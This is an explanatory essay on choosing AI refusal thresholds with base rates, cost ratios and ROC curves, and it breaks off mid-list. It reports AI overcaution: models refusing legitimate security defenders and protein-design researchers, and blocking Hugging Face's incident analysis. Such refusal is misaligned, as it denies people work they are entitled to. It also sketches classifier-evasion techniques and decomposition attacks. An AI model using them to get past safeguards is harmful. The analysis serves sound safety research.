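# Setting refusal thresholds for AI models when costs are unequal and misuse rates are uncertain

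## What a refusal policy decides

A refusal policy is a rule for deciding whether an AI model should answer a request, refuse it, or do something in between, given the request and what the developer knows about the sender. Developers need one because a model that can explain virology or repair software can also help someone prepare a pathogen or break into a network. The policy can result in a *false refusal*, which turns away a benign request (many papers call this over-refusal), or a *harmful answer*, which helps with a malicious one.

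Some requests make one of these errors unavoidable. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". A programmer types this to find holes and patch them, while an intruder who has copied somebody else's code types the same words to find holes and exploit them. A rule that depends only on the words must treat both people alike, so answering helps the intruder and refusing fails the programmer. Refusing at random only spreads the failures between them. A more intelligent reader of the text would do no better, because nothing in the text distinguishes the two people. Such requests, which serve protection and harm equally well, are usually called *dual-use*.

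The sender can add that the code is theirs, but so can the intruder. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) argues that an adversary can fabricate any context a system infers from the conversation, because the user supplies it. The paper proposes verifying facts about the person, through identity checks, institutional affiliations or professional certificates, and opening sensitive categories of knowledge only to those who pass. That would make both errors rarer but would not eliminate them, because some honest programmers have no certificate and some people with certificates are dishonest.

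A developer has to decide how a model should respond to everyone who sends a given message. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, recommends imagining 1,000 users who all send the same words, and describes the model's responses as "more like policies than individual choices". Its example is a question about which household chemicals combine into a dangerous gas. Most users who ask are curious or want to stay safe, the facts are easy to find, and the few who mean harm gain little, so the model should answer. It should be more hesitant when users ask for step-by-step instructions for making such gases. The document also says that an unhelpful response is not automatically safe, since it withholds information or finished work from people with good reasons to want it.

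### Where refusals come from

A user who meets a refusal usually cannot tell what produced it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists refusals learned in training, classifiers that run alongside the model, and offline detection after the event. Anthropic gives much the same list for the cybersecurity safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5 and adds access controls, which are rules about who may use what.

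Developers first set a model's refusal boundary in training. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* explains that the company used to train its production models either to comply fully with a prompt or to refuse it. Its o3 model, trained this way, treated a detailed question about the battery and circuit needed to ignite fireworks as benign and answered it with numbers. If o3 had treated the same prompt as suspicious, a legitimate display operator would have got no help. OpenAI has since moved to a method that also rewards partial answers. A refusal boundary learned in training is stored in the model's weights, so the developer generally cannot move it without more training. GPT-6 Astra is a partial exception. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained the model so that its refusal boundary can be made more conservative for users OpenAI has flagged as potentially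 high risk.

A classifier is a separate system, usually a smaller model, that checks prompts or responses and can block them. An input classifier checks only the prompt, and an output classifier checks only the response. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that get past each. One attack scatters a harmful question across the functions of a computer program, so that the prompt looks like ordinary code. Another has the model refer to chemical reagents as food flavourings, so that the response looks like cooking. The Anthropic team therefore built an exchange classifier, which checks the response together with the prompt as the model writes it. Hired attackers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries against it, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older pair of classifiers. That is about half the rate, though two vulnerabilities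 are too few for a reliable ratio. The new classifier also cost about 50% more to run.

Rules about accounts change what the other layers do. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a prompt asking for a working demonstration of an exploit for a published vulnerability. On an ordinary account, either a classifier stops the chat with a notice about cybersecurity risk, or the model declines to write the exploit and offers a version scanner and detection rules instead. For a defender whom OpenAI has vetted, the model writes and documents the exploit. If the vetted defender then asks to run it against a live target, the model declines, and only a more permissive version, reserved for specialised work under stronger verification, goes ahead. OpenAI also has Astra refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it judges to be higher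 risk.

Offline detection happens after the model has answered, so it cannot refuse the request, though the sender can still lose their account. It also affects how strict the earlier layers need to be. *Claude's Constitution* says that the model need not behave as if it were the last line of defence, and the same reasoning applies to a classifier with other safeguards behind it. The error rates of one layer are therefore a poor guide to those of the whole system.

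### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, and 1 in 10,000 is malicious. This share is the *base rate*, the probability that a request is malicious before anyone looks at its content. A detector gives each request a *score*, which is higher when the request looks more likely to be malicious, and the policy refuses requests that score above the *threshold*. At the chosen threshold, the detector flags 95% of malicious requests (its *detection rate*, also called the true-positive rate or recall) and 1% of benign requests (its *false-positive rate*). Together, these two rates are the detector's *operating point*. Some papers report the complements of these rates. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026), for instance, uses a missed-attack rate and a benign pass rate, which here would be 5% and 99%.

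The detection rate is the share of malicious requests that the model refuses, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign requests that it refuses. Neither depends on how common malicious requests are, so a developer can measure both on a test set that is half malicious and learn nothing about the base rate in real traffic.

Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false-positive rate. The *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic, a term from signal detection) plots the first against the second as the threshold moves. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Stefan Axelsson, 2000), a paper about software that searches computer logs for break-ins, describes the curve's main features. Every detector's curve runs from the corner where it flags nothing to the corner where it flags everything. Flagging at random gives the straight diagonal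 between them, so a useful detector's curve has to lie above that line. The curve should also have no dips, because a developer could always do better than a dip by choosing at random between the operating points on either side of it. In the running example, ignoring half of the flags at random would give a false-positive rate of 0.5% and a detection rate of 47.5%. A higher threshold that lowers the false-positive rate to 0.5% should therefore catch more than 47.5% of malicious requests. If it doesn't, the scores above the old threshold carry no further information.

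The two errors trade off along a single detector's curve, but not necessarily between detectors. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found almost no sign of a trade-off across 21 open-weight language models, with a correlation of −0.032 between the rate of refusing benign prompts and the rate of producing unsafe content for toxic ones. On one benchmark of borderline prompts, the models differed widely.

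| Model | Refused benign prompts | Unsafe answers to toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Llama and DeepSeek appear to make opposite choices on a similar trade-off curve. Qwen makes fewer errors of both kinds than Airavata. Moving a threshold could not produce that difference, so Qwen is better at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones. Most of these models are small and well behind the current frontier, and the unsafe-answer figures depend a good deal on which model does the judging. Even so, readers can learn very little about a model's safety from its refusal rate alone.

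One common way for developers to choose the point on the curve is to fix the false-positive rate in advance. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and then measured how well the result withstood attack. In a later version, they put a classifier that uses little compute in front of one that uses more. They chose the first classifier's threshold differently, setting it low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks and accepting that about 10% of all traffic would go on to the second. Refusing 10% of traffic would have been intolerable, but a false positive at the first stage only uses some extra compute and doesn't turn a user away.

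### What a flag is worth

Counting a day's traffic shows that a request flagged by the detector in the running example is probably not malicious, even though the detector sounds accurate.

| | Malicious | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 99,990 | 100,940 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 9,899,010 | 9,899,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |

Of the 100,940 flagged requests, 950 are malicious, which is 0.94%. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same figure without the counting:

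P(malicious, given a flag) = (0.0001 × 0.95) / (0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0094

The detector is working correctly. A malicious request is 95 times as likely to be flagged as a benign one (95% against 1%), and this *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of the evidence. Multiplying the starting odds of malice, 1 to 9,999, by 95 gives about 1 to 105. A flag is strong evidence, but malicious requests are so rare that a flagged request is still much more likely to be benign. A request without a flag has only about a 1 in 198,000 chance of being malicious.

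Neglecting the starting odds is called the base-rate fallacy, and Axelsson applied the idea to computer security. His introductory example is a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has just under a 1% chance of being ill. He then considered a small computer installation that logs 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real.

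Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits such a detector far more than the ability to recognise attacks does. In the running example, raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% lifts the share of flags that are correct from 0.94% to only 0.99%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1%, with detection still at 95%, lifts it to 8.7%.

Both calculations treat each event as a separate unit, and Axelsson admitted that his choice of unit, ten log records per event, avoided a real problem. The problem is worse for language models. Someone can break a plainly harmful question into a series of ordinary ones, which Wybitul calls a decomposition attack, so that no single request has to look malicious. Counting by conversation or account would give a base rate and error rates different from those in the table.

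The 0.94% figure alone is not a reason for the policy to ignore the flags. Axelsson worried that a security officer who investigates alarm after alarm and finds nothing will learn to disregard them all. The same could happen to staff who review refusal flags by hand, but not when refusals are automatic, because nobody reviews the flags. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a later paper on the same base-rate problem, notes that acting on every signal wastes resources because so many are false, but that ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

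Refusing every flagged request in the example would stop 950 harmful answers a day but cause 99,990 false refusals, or about 105 for each harmful answer stopped. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of error is, which Bayes' rule does not take into account. Anthropic tells Claude that some tasks are dangerous enough to decline even if only one user in a million could use them to cause harm, and that others are fine to carry out even if most of the people asking have bad intentions. By that standard, a 0.94% chance of malice is more than enough reason to refuse help with a mass-casualty weapon, but it does not justify withholding a warning about mixing cleaning products.

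## Turning two costs into a threshold

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) worked out how to choose between two responses by combining costs with a probability. The response with the lower average cost can be the one that suits the less likely case. In Elkan's example, a bank may be right to decline a large card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate.

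The method starts from a *cost matrix*, which has a row for each response and a column for each kind of case. In the running example, a false refusal costs 1 unit, a harmful answer costs 5,000, and a correct response costs nothing. We assume these figures here, since estimating them is a separate problem.

| | Malicious request | Benign request |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 5,000 | 0 |
| Refuse | 0 | 1 |

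Let *p* be the probability that a request is malicious, given everything the policy knows about it. Let *F* be the cost of a false refusal and *H* the cost of a harmful answer. Answering costs *p* × *H* on average, because only malicious requests do damage. Refusing costs (1 − *p*) × *F*, because only benign users lose anything. Refusing is therefore cheaper when

(1 − *p*) × *F* < *p* × *H*

and the two responses cost the same at the *break-even probability*:

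*p*\* = *F* / (*F* + *H*)

If refusing a benign request costs 1 unit and answering a malicious one costs 5,000, the break-even probability of malice is 1/5,001, or about 0.02%. A flagged request has about a 0.94% chance of being malicious, 47 times the break-even probability, so the model should refuse it even though 99% of flagged requests are benign. Answering it would cost 47 units on average, and refusing it just under 1. If answering a malicious request cost only 50 units, the break-even probability would be 1/51, or about 2%. Answering the same flagged request would then cost 0.47 units on average, less than refusing it, so the model should answer.

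The totals for a day's traffic lead to the same choices.

| Policy | False refusals | Harmful answers | Daily cost at 5,000 to 1 | Daily cost at 50 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 0 | 1,000 | 5,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Refuse flagged requests | 99,990 | 50 | 349,990 | 102,490 |
| Refuse everything | 9,999,000 | 0 | 9,999,000 | 9,999,000 |

Refusing only the flagged requests is the best of the three policies when a harmful answer is between about 105 and 198,000 times as bad as a false refusal. Answering everything is better below that range, and refusing everything is better above it. Because the range is so wide, a developer can be wrong about this ratio by a factor of ten and often still choose the right policy.

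### Costs that the simple matrix leaves out

Correct responses can also have costs, so Elkan's general formula uses differences. *F* becomes the extra cost of refusing a benign request instead of answering it, and *H* the extra cost of answering a malicious request instead of refusing it. Both differences must be positive; otherwise, one response is always best. If a developer assigns no cost to refusing benign users, the break-even probability is zero and the lowest-cost policy is to refuse everyone. If refusing a malicious user prevents no harm, the lowest-cost policy is to answer everyone.

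Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. His example is the cost matrix for a published data set on German bank loans, which assigns a cost of 1 to turning away a good customer and 0 to turning away a bad one. The bank's cash is the same after either rejection, so the matrix gives wrong totals. The threshold is still correct, because it depends only on the difference within each column. Double counting does change the threshold. If a developer credits the model with 1 unit for a useful answer and also deducts 1 unit for withholding it, the same loss counts twice and the break-even probability nearly doubles.

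The costs can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's card example, approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. Refusing a payment gains $20 if it is fraudulent and loses $20 if it is legitimate. The formula gives a break-even probability of fraud of about 15% for a $100 payment and 2% for a $10,000 payment. A refusal policy similarly needs a lower break-even probability for questions about growing pathogens than for questions about picking locks.

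### The rule as a likelihood ratio and as a slope

The break-even probability should be compared with a true probability, but a detector's score may not be one. Elkan notes, for example, that naive Bayes classifiers tend to rank cases correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. He recommends finding by experiment which score corresponds to the break-even probability.

Another form of the rule keeps the evidence in the request apart from the base rate. Since the likelihood ratio multiplies the starting odds, and the break-even odds are *F* to *H*, the policy should refuse when

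likelihood ratio > (*F* / *H*) × (odds against malice)

With starting odds of 9,999 to 1 against malice, the likelihood ratio must exceed about 2 when the cost ratio is 5,000 to 1, and about 200 when it is 50 to 1. The flag's likelihood ratio of 95 is therefore enough only at the 5,000 to 1 cost ratio. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) derives the same formula for deciding whether to release a model, replacing a harmful answer with an unsafe release and a false refusal with an unnecessary delay.

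On the ROC curve, the required likelihood ratio is a slope. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, write the expected cost of an operating point, per request, as

base rate × (1 − detection rate) × *H* + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate × *F*

Two operating points have the same cost if the line joining them has a slope of (*F* / *H*) × (odds against malice). In the paper's example, negative cases outnumber positive ones by 5 to 1, so the slope is 5 if both errors cost the same and 1/5 if a miss costs 25 times as much as a false alarm. The lowest-cost operating point is where a line with the required slope, moving in from the top left of the graph, first touches the curve.

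In the running example, the slope is 2 at a cost ratio of 5,000 to 1, so lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as each extra percentage point of false refusals adds at least 2 points of detection. At 50 to 1 the slope is 200, so an extra tenth of a point of false refusals has to add at least 20 points of detection.

The slope also shows whether the threshold is in the right place. The 0.94% figure can't show this because it averages over all flagged requests, from those that barely reach the threshold to those far above it. At the best threshold, refusing and answering a borderline request have the same expected cost. If the scores of benign and malicious requests follow normal distributions (bell curves) of equal width, the detector's two error rates determine its whole ROC curve, and a request exactly at the current threshold has a likelihood ratio of only 3.9.

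At 5,000 to 1, the threshold should then be slightly lower, with a false-positive rate of 1.5% and a detection rate of 96.5%. That would reduce the daily cost from about 350,000 units to 329,000. At 50 to 1, it should be much higher, with a false-positive rate of 0.045% and a detection rate of 74%. The daily cost would be about 17,000 units, compared with 50,000 for answering everything. If the flags are not worth acting on, a developer should therefore try a higher threshold before switching the detector off. Real scores rarely follow such neat curves, particularly at the extremes, so these figures are only illustrative.

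### Moving the threshold or improving the detector

A better detector can reduce both kinds of error, and the cost ratio affects which reduction saves more. At 5,000 to 1, most of the daily cost comes from the 50 malicious requests that the detector misses. Catching all of them would save 250,000 units a day, while cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would save only 90,000. At 50 to 1, reducing false alarms matters more, as Axelsson argued for intrusion detection. Even if the detector caught every malicious request, acting on its flags would cost more than answering everything if the false-positive rate stayed at 1%. Cutting that rate to 0.1% would bring the daily cost down to about 12,500 units, even with the 50 misses.

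The audit by Al Hasan and Biswas gives some idea of how much room there is for improvement. They tested each of their 21 models on four benchmarks:

- OR-Bench, which contains harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, along with a smaller toxic set
- XSTest, which pairs safe prompts with similar unsafe ones
- ToxiGen, which contains hate speech about demographic groups
- BOLD, which contains mostly harmless prompts taken from Wikipedia

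The models produced more than 7.1 million responses. Two language models labelled each response as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. On toxic prompts, only unsafe answers counted against a model, so it could do well without refusing, for instance by correcting a hateful premise.

The near-zero correlation between the two errors has a p-value of 0.89, so the data give no evidence of a linear relationship. But one model, Airavata, strongly affects this result. False-refusal rates on OR-Bench ranged from 0.04% to Airavata's 40.70%, which was more than three times the rate of any other model. Without Airavata, the figures in the paper's appendix give a correlation of about −0.4. A trade-off would produce a negative correlation, but with about 20 models this one could still be chance. Measurement error also matters, because random error in either measure pulls a correlation towards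 zero, and the judges agreed much less about unsafe answers (a correlation of 0.356) than about false refusals (0.990).

Other comparisons have found a strong relationship. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models and found a rank correlation of 0.89 between rejecting toxic prompts and rejecting benign ones. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026), which used freshly generated prompts, also reports a strong link between safety and false refusals across 24 models. Part of the disagreement probably comes from what each team counted as safe. Cui and colleagues measured safety by refusals, so a model that refuses readily scores high on both measures. Al Hasan and Biswas gave credit for safe answers as well as refusals.

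Neither result shows the trade-off within one model, because models differ both in their thresholds and in their ability to tell requests apart. If only their thresholds differed, models with fewer false refusals would give more harmful answers, whereas if only their ability differed, the two errors would rise and fall together. These effects can cancel out, so the correlation across models can be zero even though every model faces a strict trade-off. A developer can compare models to find one that makes fewer errors of both kinds, but cannot learn from the comparison how many more harmful answers a particular model would give if it refused less often.

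Answering that requires changing the behaviour of one model while keeping the requests the same. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, did this with system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. They wrote eight kinds of prompt, some stressing refusal and others direct answers or clarifying questions, and made each kind more or less explicit. They then separated two quantities from signal detection theory:

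*d′* = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false-positive rate)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(detection rate) + *z*(false-positive rate)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. *Discriminability*, *d′*, measures how well a model's refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones. The *criterion*, *c*, is lower when the model refuses more readily. The detector in the running example has a *d′* of about 4.

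The prompts mostly changed the criterion. Its average fell from 0.553 under prompts that stressed answering to 0.302 under prompts that stressed refusing, with a drop in all 13 models tested. Making the instructions more explicit and adding a default for uncertain cases also lowered the criterion, while average discriminability stayed close to 2.4. For a model with a *d′* of 2.4, switching from the answering prompts to the refusing ones would raise the share of unsafe requests refused from 74% to 82%, and the share of safe requests refused from 4.0% to 6.7%. That is nearly 3 more points of unsafe requests refused for each extra point of safe requests refused. If the same rates held in the running example's traffic, the switch would be worthwhile at 5,000 to 1 but not at 50 to 1.

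Discriminability differed greatly between models, so a developer who wants fewer errors of both kinds will probably gain more from changing the model than from rewording its instructions. The evidence is weaker for the most capable models. The ten open-weight models each received 850 requests under each prompt, but GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro received only 28 to 30. A small language model did most of the labelling, and a person who checked 105 responses from these three frontier models agreed with the labels on 72.

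### Setting an error budget instead of a cost

Many developers never write down a cost for a harmful answer. They limit one error rate and minimise the other, an approach called the *Neyman-Pearson* criterion. For a refusal policy, this usually means setting a maximum false-positive rate, as Cunningham and colleagues did, and choosing the threshold that catches the most malicious requests without exceeding it. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), on detecting misbehaviour in AI agents from their internal activations, presents such limits, or budgets, as an alternative to explicit costs. Its experiments use a budget and don't measure the cost of false alarms.

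Capping an error rate is attractive partly because people find costs hard to name. Li, Tong and Li (2020), in *Bridging Cost-sensitive and Neyman-Pearson Paradigms for Asymmetric Binary Classification*, cite the view that it is ethically impossible to put a cost on telling a cancer patient that they are healthy. They report that people who use cost-based methods often try one pair of costs after another until the measured error rate falls below a target they already had in mind, so the target determines the costs.

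A false-positive budget is also easier to check. Nearly all ordinary traffic is benign, so a developer can estimate the false-positive rate from it without knowing the base rate or collecting realistic attacks. The developer can also use the budget to work out how much work it creates for staff or how much service users lose. *ConformalGuard* (2026) gives the example of a phishing filter that sends 500 legitimate emails a day to analysts at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 750 if the true rate is 1.5%.

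Small errors like that are common, because a threshold that meets its budget on a sample may exceed it in general. Tong, Feng and Li simulated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 cases each in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016). For each data set, they chose the lowest threshold whose measured error rate was within a 5% budget. About half of those thresholds had true error rates above 5%. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) reports that safety classifier thresholds chosen on measured error exceeded the budget in 51.7% of settings, by 1.17 percentage points on average.

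Tong and colleagues' remedy is to set aside benign cases not used in training, rank them by score, and place the threshold high enough that the chance of exceeding the budget is small. If the threshold is the highest of *n* benign scores, the chance that the true false-positive rate exceeds a budget α is at most (1 − α)ⁿ. Keeping that chance below 5% requires at least 59 benign examples for a 5% budget and 2,995 for a 0.1% budget. With more examples, a developer can use a lower threshold with the same assurance and catch more malicious requests.

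Tong and colleagues advise limiting the more serious error, which in cancer diagnosis is the missed cancer. If a harmful answer is worse than a false refusal, a developer who limits false refusals does the opposite. The number of harmful answers then has no set limit and depends on the detector's accuracy. Limiting missed attacks instead would follow the advice, but it would require a sample of attacks that resembles future ones, which is much harder to get than a sample of ordinary requests.

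Setting a budget also implies a judgement about costs. Li and colleagues point out that, for an ideal classifier, every budget corresponds to a particular cost ratio. A developer can find that ratio by dividing the odds against malice by the slope of the ROC curve at the chosen point. The implied ratios below use the running example's base rate and the earlier bell-curve assumption.

| Limit on false refusals | Detection rate | Implied cost of a harmful answer, in false refusals |
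|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | about 2,600 |
| 0.1% | 81% | about 124 |
| 0.01% | 60% | about 10 |

Reducing the budget from 1% to 0.1% is the best choice only if a harmful answer is about 20 times less costly than the 1% budget implied, even though the change may look like a routine improvement in service. The implied cost ratio also depends on the base rate of malicious requests. If they became ten times rarer and the developer kept the 1% budget, the implied cost of a harmful answer would rise to about 26,000 false refusals, although nobody had changed their mind about how bad a harmful answer is.

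## Putting figures on false refusals and harmful answers

The 5,000 to 1 cost ratio in the running example is an assumption. A developer can replace it with an estimate by breaking each cost into parts that are easier to judge. The parts can be expressed in dollars. If one unit is $5, a false refusal costs $5 and a harmful answer costs $25,000.

### The parts of a harmful answer

The cost of answering a malicious request is roughly

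severity × chance that the sender acts × gain in the chance of success

Severity is the damage a successful attack would do. The gain is the sender's chance of success with the answer minus the chance without it, since a refusal prevents only the harm the answer would have added. Suppose an intrusion into a company's network would do $1 million of damage, half of the people who ask for help with one try it, and the answer raises their chance of success from 2% to 7%. The harmful answer then costs $1,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.05, or $25,000.

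Current refusals seem to reflect only some of these parts. *Expected Harm* (Chen, Tam and colleagues, 2026) defines expected harm as severity multiplied by the likelihood that somebody carries out the response. They found that models' refusals track how severe a harm is but not how easily someone could carry it out. A plot with a one in a million chance of doing $1 billion of damage has an expected cost of $1,000. A fraud with a 50% chance of taking $20,000 has an expected cost of $10,000. A policy based only on severity will be stricter about the plot.

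The evidence comes mainly from small open-weight models, and a language model scored severity and difficulty, with people checking a sample. The definition also leaves out how much an answer helps the attacker. For example, a stabbing is severe and easy to carry out, but a chatbot's answer adds almost nothing to what the attacker could do anyway.

### Gain over existing tools

A draft scale from Anthropic makes this comparison explicit. It rates *jailbreaks*, which are prompting techniques that get past a model's safeguards, from 0 to 4, and each level is several times more serious than the one below. A rater scores four things:

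- capability gain, or how far the technique takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have
- breadth, or how many different attacks it works for
- ease of weaponization, or how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could obtain the technique

The rater adds up the scores, but if the capability gain is zero, the final rating is zero. Each step up in level multiplies the seriousness, so adding scores is roughly like multiplying the quantities behind them, as the cost formula does. Raters may raise the final rating if they think it understates the risk, but they may not lower it.

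Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at that time would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would now score zero, even though the model would be doing the same thing, because every scanner detects the flaw.

The same change can reverse a decision in the running example. Suppose other tools improve until the intruder has a 6.95% chance of success without the model's answer. The answer then adds 0.05 percentage points to that chance instead of 5, and its cost falls from $25,000 to $250, the cost of 50 false refusals. At that ratio, the model should answer a flagged request, even though a successful intrusion would still do $1 million of damage.

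Attackers already have many alternatives. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July the model-sharing platform Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. This count doesn't measure what the models can do. A developer needs to compare its model with the best one the sender could realistically obtain and run, and repeat the comparison as the alternatives improve.

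The comparison can mislead when several developers make it at once. If two companies have equally capable models, each can conclude that its own answers add nothing to what the other's model already provides. Both would then help with misuse that they could have prevented if both had refused. A developer can avoid this by leaving out of the comparison any rival model that would probably refuse the same request.

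### The parts of a false refusal

A false refusal makes extra work for the user, and it may also delay something urgent or lead the user to switch to another model. Suppose a typical false refusal wastes $1 worth of time while the user rewords the question, and one false refusal in 10,000 delays somebody fighting off an attack, at a cost of $40,000. The rare delays add an average of $4 per false refusal, so they account for most of the $5 total even though very few users experience them.

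These delays are more likely in some kinds of work than in others. If one in 100 false refusals during incident response caused a $40,000 delay, each false refusal would cost $401 on average. The break-even probability of malice would rise from 0.02% to about 1.6%, so the model should answer a flagged request that has a 0.94% chance of being malicious.

Hugging Face met this problem when an autonomous AI agent broke into its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. They first sent the logs to leading commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers and finished the analysis in hours, when they estimate it would usually take days. The company doesn't report how much time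 its staff lost to the blocked requests, and it says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, argues that each refusal sends an incident responder back to working by hand, while attackers can choose a model that doesn't refuse. He writes for Cisco Talos, the security research group of a company that sells security products and services, so this is a vendor's view. He recommends that security teams measure how often their models refuse and keep a fallback ready. He says that switching models delayed Hugging Face's response, but gives no figure for the delay. If attackers can easily use another model, refusing them also prevents less harm, so a harmful answer counts for less when weighed against a false refusal.

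The best evidence on how often models refuse cybersecurity defenders comes from a student competition. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 legitimate requests that student teams made while defending live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of them. The refusal rate was 43.8% for requests about hardening systems against attack, 34.3% for analysing malware and zero for analysing logs.

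Models refused requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as requests without them (30.5% against 11.2%). They also refused more often when the user stated that the work was authorised (21.8% against 11.6%). Removing these statements from the same requests lowered the refusal rate to 13.7%, which suggests that the statements themselves caused some of the refusals.

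The effect of the keywords is less certain, because requests that mention exploits may also ask for riskier things. Keywords and claims of authorisation together predicted refusals only slightly better than chance, while a measure of each request's overall meaning predicted them well. The reported rates also imply that only about 5% of requests contained the keywords, so the paper's highest refusal rate, 50% for requests with both keywords and a claim of authorisation, is based on about ten conversations.

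The three models in the study date from 2024. The researchers identified refusals by matching phrases and counted vague or evasive answers as refusals. Every request was benign, so the study estimates false refusals but not how many attackers the same behaviour would have stopped.

### Refusals in biological research

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 prompts about protein design. The prompts form 47 sets of three, and those in a set share the same task but have different targets. The benign version concerns a human protein, the borderline version a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and the dual-use version a toxin or a protein from an organism under the strictest controls. Each model received every prompt five times, and a panel of language models classified the answers.

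Strict refusals, which exclude partial answers, ranged from 0.1% of responses for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. The refusal rates for benign and dual-use prompts better show how well the models distinguished between the two.

| Model | Refused benign prompts | Refused dual-use prompts | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100.0% | 67.1 |
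| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 29.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100.0% | 23.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4 |

Weidener and colleagues rank the models by the difference in the last column, which puts Grok first. But this measure gives a point of false refusals the same weight as a point of detection, even if one error is much worse than the other. Compared with Grok, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 18.3 points more of the dual-use prompts and 29.9 points more of the benign ones. If dual-use prompts stood for malicious requests and 1 in 10,000 requests were malicious, Opus 4.5 would be the better choice whenever a harmful answer was more than about 16,000 times as bad as a false refusal. Grok would be the better choice at the running example's ratio of 5,000.

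Opus 4.7's refusals are harder to justify on these figures. It refused more than twice as many benign prompts as Opus 4.5, which already refused every dual-use prompt. The extra refusals may provide some protection against disguised requests, which the benchmark doesn't include.

The benchmark has other limits. The researchers assigned risk levels from official lists and database labels, and no expert judged whether each refusal was warranted. The dual-use prompts still have a legitimate research purpose, so refusing all of them is not necessarily right. Weidener and colleagues work at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence and had noticed uneven refusals in their own use of the models. They accessed the models through commercial services, so a refusal could have come from the model or from a separate filter.

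Refusals do more damage when a model runs a chain of tasks, because one refusal can stop the whole chain. If each of ten steps had an independent 3% chance of a false refusal, 74% of the chains would finish. If the chance were 33%, about 2% would. These figures are only illustrative, because real refusals cluster around particular tasks. Still, a developer who counts each refusal as one lost answer will underestimate the damage in automated work.

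Some users will leave after a false refusal. If one in 1,000 false refusals cost the company a customer who pays $240 a year, the average loss would be $0.24 per false refusal. The Hugging Face case shows that users do switch, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often. Malicious users can also switch, which reduces the benefit of refusing them. Both effects raise the break-even probability.

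### Estimates of catastrophic misuse

The cost of helping with a biological attack is much harder to estimate than the cost of an intrusion. Peppin, Reuel, Casper and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, argue that estimating it requires both a sound account of how AI could raise the risk and a robust way to test that account. Measuring what a model knows about biology is therefore not enough on its own.

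Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, sets out a model of one scenario, in which a person acting alone or in a very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. The estimate combines six quantities:

- the number of people with each level of scientific training
- the share who could make a virus in a laboratory
- the share whom somebody would catch or stop
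- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, about 20%
- the number of deaths if it does, about 2.5 million

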